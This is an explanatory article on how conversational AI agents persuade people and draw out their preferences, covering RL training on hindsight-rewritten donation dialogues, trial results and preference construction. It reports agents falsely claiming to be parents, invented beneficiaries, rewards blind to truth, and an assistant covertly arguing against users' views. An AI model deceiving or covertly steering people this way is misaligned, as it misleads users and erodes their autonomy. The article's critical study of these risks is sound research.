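# Steering a person's beliefs or opinions with conversational AI: ethics and measurement

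## What does it mean to steer a conversation partner?

To steer a conversation partner is to choose words for their effect on what that person will say, believe, feel or do. A teacher steers when she asks a question whose answer she already knows, and a nurse does when she chats about the weather before giving an injection. Swindlers steer people too, so the term is neutral. Conversational AI can now steer people as well, and researchers have begun to study how it does so, how much it influences them and when it should not.

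These programs run on language models. A language model is a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next, so it can produce a plausible reply when given the beginning of a conversation. A dialogue agent is a language model set up to pursue a goal over several turns of conversation, where a turn is one message and its reply. The goal might be to find out a patient's symptoms or to get a donation.

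### One good answer, or several turns with a plan

An assistant can tell someone how to get red wine out of a tablecloth in one correct reply. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* that persuading or counselling someone takes a different skill. The agent has to make remarks that don't achieve the goal themselves but build rapport or bring out a fact that will make a later remark work. In their sample conversations about giving to charity, agents running on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, often gave up as soon as the person expressed doubt about charities. An agent that the researchers had trained on whole conversations tried to find out the reason for the doubt and address it.

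General-purpose models have since become much better at this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 written instructions to raise money for the charity Save the Children, and the model raised more than professional fundraisers did. Steering still differs from answering in that one has to judge a steering move by what the partner does afterwards, rather than on its own.

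An agent usually gets its goal in one of two ways. Whoever deploys the model can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. Or a developer can post-train the model, which means training the finished model further until it behaves in the chosen way. Hong and colleagues used post-training with a reward, a score for each conversation that training is meant to increase. Their reward was the amount the person agreed to donate, up to $2, regardless of their reasons.

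### Drawing something out, and changing something

An agent may steer a conversation to learn something from its partner, such as a preference or a symptom, which researchers call elicitation. It may also steer to change what the partner thinks or does, and a good persuader does a fair amount of eliciting in the process.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, showed that people trying to persuade each other ask questions as well as make appeals. They collected 1,017 typed dialogues in which one online worker tried to get another to donate part of their pay to Save the Children, and in 300 of these they labeled the persuader's sentences by strategy. Seven of the ten strategies were appeals, meant to change the listener's mind with facts, sad stories, the charity's credentials or the persuader's own promise to donate. The other three were inquiries, such as "Have you donated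 to charity before?" or "Do you have kids?", meant to make the appeals more personal and put the two people on better terms. Inquiries made up about a fifth of the sentences that used any strategy.

In an invented exchange, an agent collecting for a children's charity asks a woman whether she has given to charity before. She says she used to, until she read about a charity that spent most of its income on its own offices. The agent asks what she would want to know before giving again, and she says she would want to know where the money goes. The agent then tells her what share of each pound reaches the children and suggests a small first gift. Its two questions contained no argument, but without them it might have led with a story about a hungry child, which would not have addressed her objection.

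Elicitation and persuasion also differ in how success is measured. Elicitation succeeds when the agent knows what the person in fact wants, while persuasion succeeds when the agent has changed what the person thinks or wants. The distinction is not always clear. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on the sole, and so has no preference about it for the agent to find. Once the agent explains that lug depth affects which terrain she can safely walk on, she may well have one, and it is then hard to say whether the agent discovered the preference or created it.

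### Four recurring cases

Four kinds of agent cover most of the range.

- A charity agent talks to someone who has just earned a small sum and asks for part of it as a donation. Wang and colleagues set up the task between people, and Hong and colleagues later trained an agent to do it.
- An interviewing agent asks what someone wants, so that a program can act on the answers. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had the model GPT-4 question people for five minutes, with open questions, yes-or-no questions or invented test cases, and then predict such things as which articles they would want to read.
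- A health agent answers the questions of a parent who hesitates over a vaccine. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, offered one to parents of schoolgirls in Shanghai and Anhui Province in China, where most families must pay for the vaccine against HPV, the virus behind almost all cervical cancer.
- A general assistant helps with everyday tasks while following a hidden instruction to push a policy. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran such an assistant with orders to argue against each user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

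### Belief, attitude, preference and behaviour

Studies of these agents variously measure effects on beliefs, attitudes, preferences and behaviour. A belief is what a person takes to be true, for instance that the HPV vaccine is safe. An attitude is how much she favours or dislikes something, such as vaccinating her daughter. Psychologists use the word this way, but philosophers use it more broadly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes belief itself as an attitude. A preference is for one option over another, such as spending money on the vaccine rather than on something else. Behaviour is what she does, in this case whether she books the appointment.

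Each of these can change without the next one changing. A mother may learn that the vaccine is safe but still dislike the idea. She may like the idea but prefer to keep the money, since the imported version costs $183 a dose. Or she may want the vaccine more than the money but never get round to booking an appointment.

The trial by Hou and colleagues shows such a gap. For two weeks, 1,294 parents had access to the chatbot, while 1,377 others had only the usual local vaccination campaign. In the chatbot group, 7.1% of parents had their daughter vaccinated or, more often, booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the others. The chatbot group also learned more about HPV, but the two groups did not differ significantly in willingness to vaccinate or confidence in the vaccine. More than seven in ten parents had been willing at the outset, so the most likely explanation is that the chatbot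 helped willing people to act. Nearly half of the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the others.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding in politics. The study tested fifteen versions of an agent that asked British adults to sign a real petition. A version's effect on support for the petition was almost unrelated to its effect on signatures, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A follow-up study of eight persuasion strategies gave a similar result, but with so few versions and strategies, both studies could have missed a modest link. Other results are more convincing evidence that changing attitudes differs from getting people to act. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies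 for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

### Reading the size of an effect

To say that an agent caused a change, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. They estimate this with a randomised experiment, in which people are assigned by chance either to talk to the agent or to join a control group that has no conversation or one about a neutral topic. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, so the agent probably caused any difference at the end.

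A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. In the vaccine trial, willingness fell in both the chatbot group (from 74.3% to 70.9%) and the control group (from 72.1% to 68.1%), so there is no reason to blame the chatbot for the decline. Looking only at the chatbot group would have made the chatbot seem harmful.

Many studies report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers normally spread around their average, and the effect is

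$$\frac{\text{mean of the treated group} - \text{mean of the control group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare a study that used a five-point scale with one that used a hundred-point scale. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. In the vaccine trial, the effect on vaccinations and bookings was 7.1 minus 1.8, or 5.3 percentage points. Headline writers can also report the same result as a roughly fourfold increase if that sounds better.

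Velez and colleagues report one result in several units. At the end of their study, a single conversation with an agent that openly argued against their view of basic income moved some participants by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. When the researchers treated one of their questions as a yes-or-no vote, the same conversation shifted the result by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks with the hidden instruction produced shifts of 0.034 standard deviations and 1 percentage point. There is no fixed conversion between these units, because the number of votes changed by a modest shift in opinion depends on how many people are close to the dividing line.

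"Percentage points" don't always mean a share of people. In the policy conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues ran, they are points on a 0–100 scale of agreement, and in their fundraising experiment they are pence out of a £1 bonus.

### Persuasion, manipulation and two problems

Persuasion is an attempt to change someone's belief, attitude or decision through communication. An attempt implies an intention, which is hard to attribute to a program. *Artificial Influence (2023)*, a paper on AI-driven persuasion, therefore uses a wider definition that covers any way an AI system changes its users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it. One of its examples is a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, which Google had not intended. The intention is easy to identify in the cases of the charity agent and the hidden instruction, because someone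 chose the reward or wrote the prompt.

Manipulation can be provisionally defined as influence that is objectionable because of how it works on a person, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. Philosophers usually distinguish it from both coercion and rational persuasion (*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018), but they dispute its boundaries. Possible everyday examples include guilt trips, exaggeration, and making someone doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on yours.

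A recurring problem in this subject is that the same ability can serve good and bad ends. In the fundraising experiment, people who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more of their £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had had a neutral chat. Professional fundraisers raised about 7 pence more than the neutral chat. Finding a person's doubt, answering it and asking at the right moment would also help raise money for a fraudulent charity. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, which they tested on emotional support and donations, can be used for good or ill.

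A measured change of mind also does not show whether the agent brought it about fairly. The woman who asked where the money goes could have heard a true figure or an invented one. If she believed it, she would give the same amount, and the agent would earn the same reward. In the policy conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Nobody assigned the false claims at random, so these figures cannot prove that a lie works as well as the truth. They do suggest that neither the size of an effect nor the listener's impression reveals much about how honest the agent was.

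## How is an agent trained to steer a whole conversation?

Researchers who want an agent to plan ahead usually treat a conversation as a game with many moves and one score at the end. *Dialogue Action Tokens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares conversation to chess, except that nobody can see the rules by which the other side responds.

### A conversation as a series of decisions

The mathematical name for such a game is a Markov decision process. Its state is everything that the two sides have said so far, and its action is the agent's next utterance. The partner's reply, which the agent can't predict with certainty, then produces a new state. The reward, which in the donation task is the size of the gift, comes when the conversation is over. Training looks for the policy, or rule for choosing the next utterance, with the highest expected value of

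$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, which is zero until the last step. The discount factor $\gamma$ is just below 1 (0.99 in Hong and colleagues' work), so an early gift counts slightly more than the same gift later. Hong and colleagues treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as an action because a language model writes one token at a time, but the reasoning is the same for whole utterances.

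The agent can't directly observe much of what matters about a person, such as their budget or past experience with charities. *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) models these traits as a hidden variable that affects both the person's replies and the reward. The agent therefore benefits from asking questions, because an answer can reveal the trait that determines which appeal to use.

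### Why copying people does not teach planning

The simplest way to build a persuasive agent is to train a language model to imitate transcripts of human persuaders. The agent then learns what persuaders tend to say, whether or not it persuades anyone. Training on only the most successful transcripts gives the agent few examples of refusal, so it doesn't learn how to recover from one.

Optimising single replies has a different flaw. The usual post-training rewards a chat model for how good one reply looks to a rater. Hong, Levine and Dragan point out that in 2023, models trained this way would answer a request for holiday plans with a plausible itinerary. A good travel agent would first ask whether the customer was an active person, or how going to the beach sounded.

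In a hypothetical example, a charity agent can either appeal for money now or ask what is holding the person back. The appeal gets $2 from one person in five, or 40 cents on average. The question gets nothing at first, but the agent can then use the answer to get $2 from half of people, or $1 on average. A trainer will therefore prefer the appeal if they score only the immediate result, and the question if they score the whole conversation.

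### Rewriting conversations in hindsight

Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, can teach an agent that asking the question leads to more reward, but only if the agent has examples of someone asking it. Trying strategies on real people until something works is slow and expensive, and human transcripts contain few examples of skilled persuasion. Hong and colleagues note that it is easier to see what one should have said after hearing the other person's reply, so they improve old transcripts before any training.

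Training starts with 1,017 human conversations about Save the Children from 2019. GPT-3.5 is given a finished conversation and told to act as a mentor to charity workers. It lists three places where the worker could have done better and writes a better line for each. In one conversation, the worker had told the donor that any amount would do and that the choice was theirs. GPT-3.5's new line suggested a first gift of $1 instead. The program picks one of the three new lines at random, puts it into the conversation and deletes everything after it.

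Another version of GPT-3.5 then writes a new ending, playing both sides. The researchers had trained it on 100 of the human dialogues because the models they tried without this training often played donors who were too agreeable and too formal. In the example, the donor now answers informally, "It's sound good... I will do that". For some endings, the researchers used a version trained on the quarter of conversations with the lowest donations, so that the agent would also encounter difficult people.

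Finally, GPT-3.5 reads the new conversation in the role of an accountant. It discards the conversation if the donor never decides, and otherwise records the gift, which here is $1. The researchers repeated this procedure to build a collection of conversations five times the size of the original.

A smaller model, LLaMA-7B, then learns from this collection by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of examples and no new conversations. It can learn a good opening from one conversation and a good answer to a refusal from another, even if no conversation contains both.

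### How the agent picks its next utterance

The learning algorithm estimates $Q(s,a)$, the reward the agent can eventually expect if it says $a$ in state $s$ and continues well, and $V(s)$, the reward it can expect in state $s$ before it chooses what to say. $Q-V$ measures how much better an utterance is than the usual alternatives. In the invented example, $Q$ is 0.40 for the appeal and 1.00 for the question. If the agent is equally likely to choose either and $V$ is the average of the two values, $V$ is 0.70. $Q-V$ is then −0.3 for the appeal and +0.3 for the question.

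The algorithm learns $Q$ by working backwards from the end of each conversation:

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma V(s')$$

where $s'$ is the state after the partner has replied. At the last turn, $r$ is the gift. One turn earlier $r$ is zero, so an utterance is worth what the state it led to is worth, minus a small discount. Repeating this gives a question credit for a gift that came six turns later. In practice the algorithm sets $V$ somewhere between the average and the best of the utterances in its data. It stays cautious about utterances that nobody in the data has tried, since a fixed collection can't correct an overly optimistic guess about them.

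The agent then chooses utterance $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, e^{\alpha\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the base probability, or how likely a model that only copies the collected conversations would be to say $a$. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the estimated values count, and the sign $\propto$ means the results must be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose the question and the appeal each have a base probability of 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 2. The question gets a weight of $0.5 \times e^{0.6} = 0.911$ and the appeal $0.5 \times e^{-0.6} = 0.274$. Dividing each by their sum gives about 77% for the question and 23% for the appeal. With $\alpha = 0$ the agent would copy its data, and with $\alpha = 10$ it would ask the question more than 99% of the time.

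The base probability keeps the agent's language normal, because a sentence that nobody would say starts with a probability near zero, which stays small after the multiplication. But it does not exclude common sentences that are false when a machine says them.

### The donation experiment

Hong and colleagues compared six agents on a donation task and ran a similar comparison for emotional counselling. In the donation task, 15 people talked to each agent three times, in random order and without knowing which agent was which. Each conversation lasted at most ten turns, and people could keep any of the $2 they did not donate. Each agent also had 400 conversations with users simulated by GPT-3.5, which was instructed to be philanthropic, caring, unfriendly or sceptical.

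| Agent | Mean gift from people | Mean gift from simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 choosing from a list of strategies | $0.51 | $0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 searching ahead through strategies | $0.42 | $0.35 |
| LLaMA copying the best human transcripts | $0.31 | $0.42 |
| LLaMA copying the best hindsight conversations | $0.35 | $0.51 |
| LLaMA with reinforcement learning on imagined conversations | $0.52 | $0.64 |
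| LLaMA with reinforcement learning on hindsight conversations | $0.57 | $0.85 |

With real people, the hindsight agent's lead of 5 cents over the next best agent is well within chance. Gifts varied widely, with a standard deviation of $0.75 for the hindsight agent and $0.62 for the runner-up. Three conversations with each of 15 people make 45 per agent. The standard error, which is the typical size of a difference that arises by chance alone, is then

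$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2}{45}+\frac{0.62^2}{45}} \approx 0.145$$

or nearly three times the observed difference. An experiment with a good chance of detecting a true difference of 5 cents would need about 3,000 conversations per agent. Even the figure of 45 is uncertain, because the paper also gives a total of nine conversations per person, which is too few for six agents. The 26-cent lead over the agent that copied human transcripts is about twice its standard error. That is some evidence that planning beats copying, though not much.

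With simulated users, the agent's 21-cent lead over the runner-up is about twelve times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. Hong and colleagues point out that half of the simulated users were unfriendly or sceptical and that their agent is best at dealing with sceptics, which may explain the lead. The agent may also have learned to handle GPT-3.5 in particular, since GPT-3.5 helped to write its training conversations and also played the donors. The simulated donors were a doubtful guide to how the other agents do with people, too. GPT-3.5 with a list of strategies came third with people, one cent behind the runner-up, but fifth out of six in simulation.

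### What the reward leaves out

In one published sample conversation, a donor doesn't want to hear more about the charity because they have their own children to worry about. The hindsight agent, a language model with no children, replies that it has "children of my own" and hates to see them suffer, then brings up children dying of cholera. Hong and colleagues present the exchange as an example of the agent adapting its appeal to the person.

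The reward does not penalise falsehoods. The accountant's instructions cover only whether the donor reached a decision and how much they gave. A human persuader may truthfully mention their children, but an agent trained on such lines can learn that the lines raise money without learning when they are true.

The rewriting step can also introduce invented details. For the conversation in which GPT-3.5 proposed a first gift of $1, it also proposed telling the donor about Ahmad, a boy in Syria who can now go to school thanks to the charity's donors. The printed conversation doesn't mention Ahmad. If mentioning him persuades donors, the training will favour doing so whether or not he exists. But the agent's errors don't always help the charity. In another sample conversation, it says the charity helped "more than 155" children last year, presumably instead of 155 million.

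The researchers mention the option of adding a system that looks up facts. That might correct the charity's figures, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the agent from claiming to be a parent. In their three-sentence ethics statement, they accept that "superhuman abilities in the realm of persuasion can be used for harm" and say they chose relatively benign tasks.

### Earlier methods

An agent could choose one of the strategies that Wang, Shi and colleagues labelled in the 2019 conversations and then find words for it, but the labels do little to predict who will donate. The 2019 study tested ten strategies on 252 conversations and found a significant link with donations for only one, giving information about the donation itself. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) used language models to label all 1,017 conversations and also found that strategy categories had limited power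 to predict donations, and that making people feel guilty seemed to backfire.

GDP-Zero, which Yu, Chen and Yu published in 2023, is the searching agent in the table. Before each reply, a language model simulates both sides of the conversation under various strategies, and the agent uses the one with the best simulated outcome. GDP-Zero needs no further training, but the person has to wait while the simulations run, so Hong and colleagues limited it to ten simulated dialogues.

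Hong, Levine and Dragan instead used simulated conversations to train the agent. Their language model invents different kinds of people and writes conversations in which the agent succeeds or fails, as instructed. It then revises the conversations so that the people don't reveal everything about themselves at once. An agent trained on such conversations with offline reinforcement learning came second in the donation experiment. According to the later paper, agents trained this way don't learn to recover from a negative reaction, which the rewritten human conversations were meant to teach.

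Reinforcement learning can also damage a model's language until people can no longer understand it. Li and colleagues avoid this by leaving the language model, Llama-2-7B, unchanged and using reinforcement learning to train only a small second network. This network takes the model's internal summary of the conversation and produces 64 numbers. The program converts these into two artificial tokens and puts them in front of the conversation to influence the next utterance.

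The test of the method used Sotopia, a set of 450 simulated social situations, with GPT-4 as the judge. The steered model scored 3.59, compared with 3.24 without steering and 3.53 for GPT-4 as a player. Each score has a standard error of about 0.13 or 0.14, so the steering probably helped, but the lead over GPT-4 is within the margin of error. No people took part, and the conversations lasted only three rounds.

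### Advising a strong model instead of training a weak one

Developers often don't allow outsiders to retrain their strongest models, and retraining them would be expensive anyway. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025), in *Planning without Search*, therefore left GPT-4 unchanged and trained a small network to evaluate its plans. GPT-4 first proposes a plan, such as telling a sceptical donor about the charity's achievements. It then generates two good and two bad outcomes, and the small network estimates how likely each one is. In the published example, the network estimates a probability of 0.11 that the donor becomes interested and 0.58 that the donor remains unconvinced. Given these estimates, GPT-4 changes its plan and offers financial reports instead.

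Over 100 test runs with sceptical simulated donors, this agent raised $0.87 on average, compared with $0.78 for the best search method and $0.54 for GPT-4 with ordinary step-by-step prompting. The average fell to $0.53 when GPT-4 received a single estimate of success instead of the list of outcomes, apparently because it needed to know what might go wrong. Hong, Dragan and Levine acknowledge that their work provides no way to avoid or mitigate harmful uses.

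Newer models may not need such an adviser, since the Claude Opus 4.6 fundraising agent worked from written instructions.

### Rewarding every turn

When an agent gets $1 after ten utterances, the reward doesn't directly show which of them led to it. Much of the newer work therefore rewards the agent after each turn. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) found whole conversations hard to optimise, so they split them up and rewarded each utterance by how much it changed a simulated listener's agreement with a claim.

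This seems to be the short-sighted training that fails to teach planning. Even so, the small model trained this way moved simulated listeners by 17.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 12.5 for the much larger GPT-4o. Agreement with a claim can grow a little at every turn, so the method may suit debate better than fundraising, where a useful question may help only at the end. The agent also received a list of likely objections and an estimate of how strongly the listener held each one. Without this information, the same training produced a shift of 14.6 points.

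In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train agents on whole conversations but also score each utterance on six criteria, including progress towards the goal and care for the relationship. The scoring gives more weight to the relationship at the beginning of the conversation and to the goal in the middle. This training raised goal achievement in simulated social situations by an average of 9.2 percentage points. Using a better general model helped more than this training did. On one benchmark, GPT-5.5 without the training achieved 69.0% of its goals, compared with 59.6% for the best small trained model.

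Simulated listeners also let researchers measure a change of mind without waiting for the listener to express it. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) used the model Qwen3-14B as a listener and gave it a different hidden personality in each scenario. One listener is a senior doctor who opposes a hospital's new sepsis procedure and secretly fears that the change will reopen an old investigation.

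After each turn, the program makes a temporary copy of the conversation and puts three yes-or-no questions to the listener: whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. For each question, the program subtracts the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes". The average of the three results is the listener's belief $B_t$, which lies between −1 and 1, and the reward for the turn is

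$$\frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

The agent never sees the questions. At the end it receives a further 3 points if the listener accepts, 1 if the listener accepts on a condition, −1 if there is no decision and −3 if the listener refuses. A second model adds or subtracts up to 2 points for the quality of the strategy.

After this training, a small model won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios. The same model reached 35.8% when trained only on the final reward, and the best model that received only a prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 25.8%. With only the belief reward, full acceptance was 19.2%, because the agent made listeners more receptive but had little incentive to ask them for a decision. Doubling the weight of the belief reward also lowered acceptance, to 30.0%.

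The trained agent began about 80% of conversations with a question about the listener's concerns and later moved to practical plans and requests for commitment. Liu and colleagues attribute this pattern to the training alone, but they had already instructed every agent in the prompt to "Diagnose first".

None of these rewards depends on whether the agent's statements are true. None of the three questions covers whether the listener feels pressured, although Liu and colleagues suggest adding one that does, and they leave ethical constraints to future work. Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, reward agreement and donations and subtract points when someone changes their mind after agreeing. The agent therefore loses points even when a donor thinks it over and withdraws for a good reason.

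Rewarding an agent for convincing its listener may also favour style over sound argument. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected debates between 13 students and nine versions of language-model agents. Crowdworkers found all nine more persuasive than any of the students. When a program decided the winners by formal rules of argument, the models did substantially worse and the students could compete with them.

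### Practising on simulated people

The gains from these newer training methods come from conversations with simulated partners, which can be easier to succeed with than real people. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *MIMESIS* that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users in customer-service tasks, but with 82.4% to 84.4% of users simulated by leading commercial models. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulated users volunteered more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong, which may explain the difference.

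*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. They were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. All three studies concern customer service, where both sides usually want the same thing. Persuasion probably depends even more than customer service does on how readily the partner objects.

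One remedy is to train the simulator as well. *TRACER* (2026) describes a simulated customer that first learns from real dialogues and then practises whole conversations, where it is rewarded for following the course of the real dialogue until the customer buys or leaves. A more realistic simulator would also give a dishonest agent better practice.

Phan and colleagues trained their simulator on human conversations, together with people's own accounts of what they were thinking as they typed. The simulator writes a private thought before each reply. During the agent's training, a coach notes how the agent could have served the user better, as in the hindsight idea, but this coach reads the private thought as well as the reply. The trained agent did better with nine kinds of simulated user that it had not encountered before.

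## Does asking about a preference change it?

A simulated user has its preferences written into its prompt, but an agent serving real people has to ask what they want, and the way it asks can affect their answers.

### Ways of asking

In the 2023 study by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 asked several kinds of question, which have different strengths. Open questions, such as what hobbies someone has and why they enjoy them, let people mention things GPT-4 would not have raised, but they take more effort to answer. Yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone likes reading about health, are easier. Questions about invented cases, such as a made-up article, can reveal exceptions that people forget when they describe their tastes in general.

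The study had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which articles someone would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. After the questions, GPT-4 estimated how likely the person was to say yes to each of a series of new cases. The researchers then checked how much probability it had given the person's actual answers. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of answering questions.

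In six of ten comparisons, questioning people led to better final predictions than having them write the paragraph. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three subjects, but each group had only 20 to 30 people, and some of the differences could be due to chance. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing the paragraph.

The best kind of question may depend on how far the conversation has progressed. In *When and How to Ask* (2026), 328 people read scripted conversations with a recommendation system and chose the reply they would like next. They preferred questions about general features early in the conversation and particular items later. These choices show which replies people like, which may differ from the ones that help an agent understand them.

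### The most informative question

An agent can also calculate which question to ask. In Bayesian elicitation, it keeps a list of things the person might want, with a probability for each, and updates the probabilities after every answer. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of possibility $i$. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The expected information gain of a question is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

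$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[p(\theta \mid y; x)]\big]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $\theta$ what the person wants.

Suppose a shopping agent thinks a customer for hiking boots is equally likely to be any of four types, a day walker or a mountaineer with either a small or a large budget. The entropy of its belief is 2 bits. If it asks whether the customer mostly goes on day walks, either answer leaves two equally likely types, or 1 bit of entropy, so the agent gains 1 bit of information.

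Asking whether the customer wants cheap boots for day walks has a one-in-four chance of getting a yes, which would identify the customer's type. A no leaves three equally likely types, or 1.58 bits of entropy. The average entropy after the answer is $0.75 \times 1.58 = 1.19$ bits, down from 2 bits, so the answer provides 0.81 bits of information on average.

These figures assume that every customer answers exactly as their type should. The same gain can be written as

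$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[p(y;x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(y \mid \theta; x)]\big]$$

which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the part that would remain even if the agent knew what the person wanted. If each type gives the expected answer only 80% of the time, the question about day walks gains just $1 - 0.72 = 0.28$ bits.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) applied this formula to language models. The model proposes a varied set of possibilities, discards those that conflict with earlier answers and gives the rest equal weight. It then writes several candidate questions, and the program selects the one with the highest estimated gain. In the game 20 Questions, where one player guesses what the other is thinking of, the method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply telling the model to ask questions. It also improved film recommendations.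 Without the check against earlier answers, even GPT-4o often proposed possibilities that they had ruled out.

A question can have a large information gain and still not be useful. If the shop sells only one boot in the customer's size, their budget and plans make no difference to the recommendation. Some systems therefore estimate the value of information, which is how much an answer would improve the decision. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this idea to assistants that assign probabilities to whole preference profiles or to single preferences. Somebody still has to decide what counts as an improvement. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) studies how a model's preferences about what to find out shape the information it collects, and notes that other people might value different information.

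### Interviews led by AI

Researchers have begun to use language models to conduct whole interviews. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 students to a typed interview with either a trained person or a small AI model. The interviews covered times when the students had needed help with their studies. The researchers wrote the main questions and let the model write only the follow-ups.

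The AI asked more than twice as many questions in about the same time, and the students wrote roughly 65% more. Two raters scored how specific the answers were on a five-point scale and found no difference, but with so few students the study could have missed a difference of up to three quarters of a point. The researchers excluded the AI's four interviews from the first day, when it repeated questions and once produced long, irrelevant passages.

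*InterviewPlayground* (2026) is a larger study, with 450 people, but all five of its interviewers were AIs. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) warns that an AI interviewer may misunderstand answers or leave relevant details out of its summary. Such errors matter for preferences because a program may act on the summary alone.

### Preferences made on the spot

All these methods work best if people already have preferences to report. *The Construction of Preference*, edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic, argues that people often construct a preference while answering. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which two equivalent ways of asking produced different answers.

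Slovic's earlier article, also called *The Construction of Preference*, describes one such experiment, run on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose between two bets. The safer bet gave them an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave them a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. They later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one.

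People seem to price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it too little, but they pay more attention to the chance of winning when they choose between bets. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments to discredit the finding and got the same reversals. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but few conversations with a shopping agent include any of these.

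Wording can also change the preferences people report. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, recall a classic finding that people like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. An agent that asks a patient to weigh treatments would face the same problem. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment where people chose between two paths on a game board. Replacing the question "Which path do you prefer?" with a different one significantly changed their choices, though not in the direction the researchers had intended.

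People hold some preferences before anyone asks about them. A lifelong vegetarian, for example, will turn down a steak however the waiter describes it. *Values and preferences*, a review of the psychology, points out that calling preferences "constructed" can mean several things. If it only means that context has some influence, then all preferences are constructed and the word is not very informative. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that making a choice changes preferences mostly when they were already weak or uncertain.

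Shoppers are often unsure what they want. Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, such as its neckline and material, and let them request examples or an explanation if they didn't know their preference. Every participant requested one or the other at least once. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after requesting examples and in 75% after requesting an explanation.

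The researchers then built a test in which simulated shoppers discover their preferences in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it knew all the preferences at the start. Shoppers who were still forming their preferences picked the right item only 27.6% of the time after five turns of conversation with the model. The test gives each shopper a target item at the start, so there is always a right preference to discover. The sweater study had no target. It shows that examples and explanations help people give an answer, but different examples might have led to a different answer.

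### Do conversations with AI have this effect?

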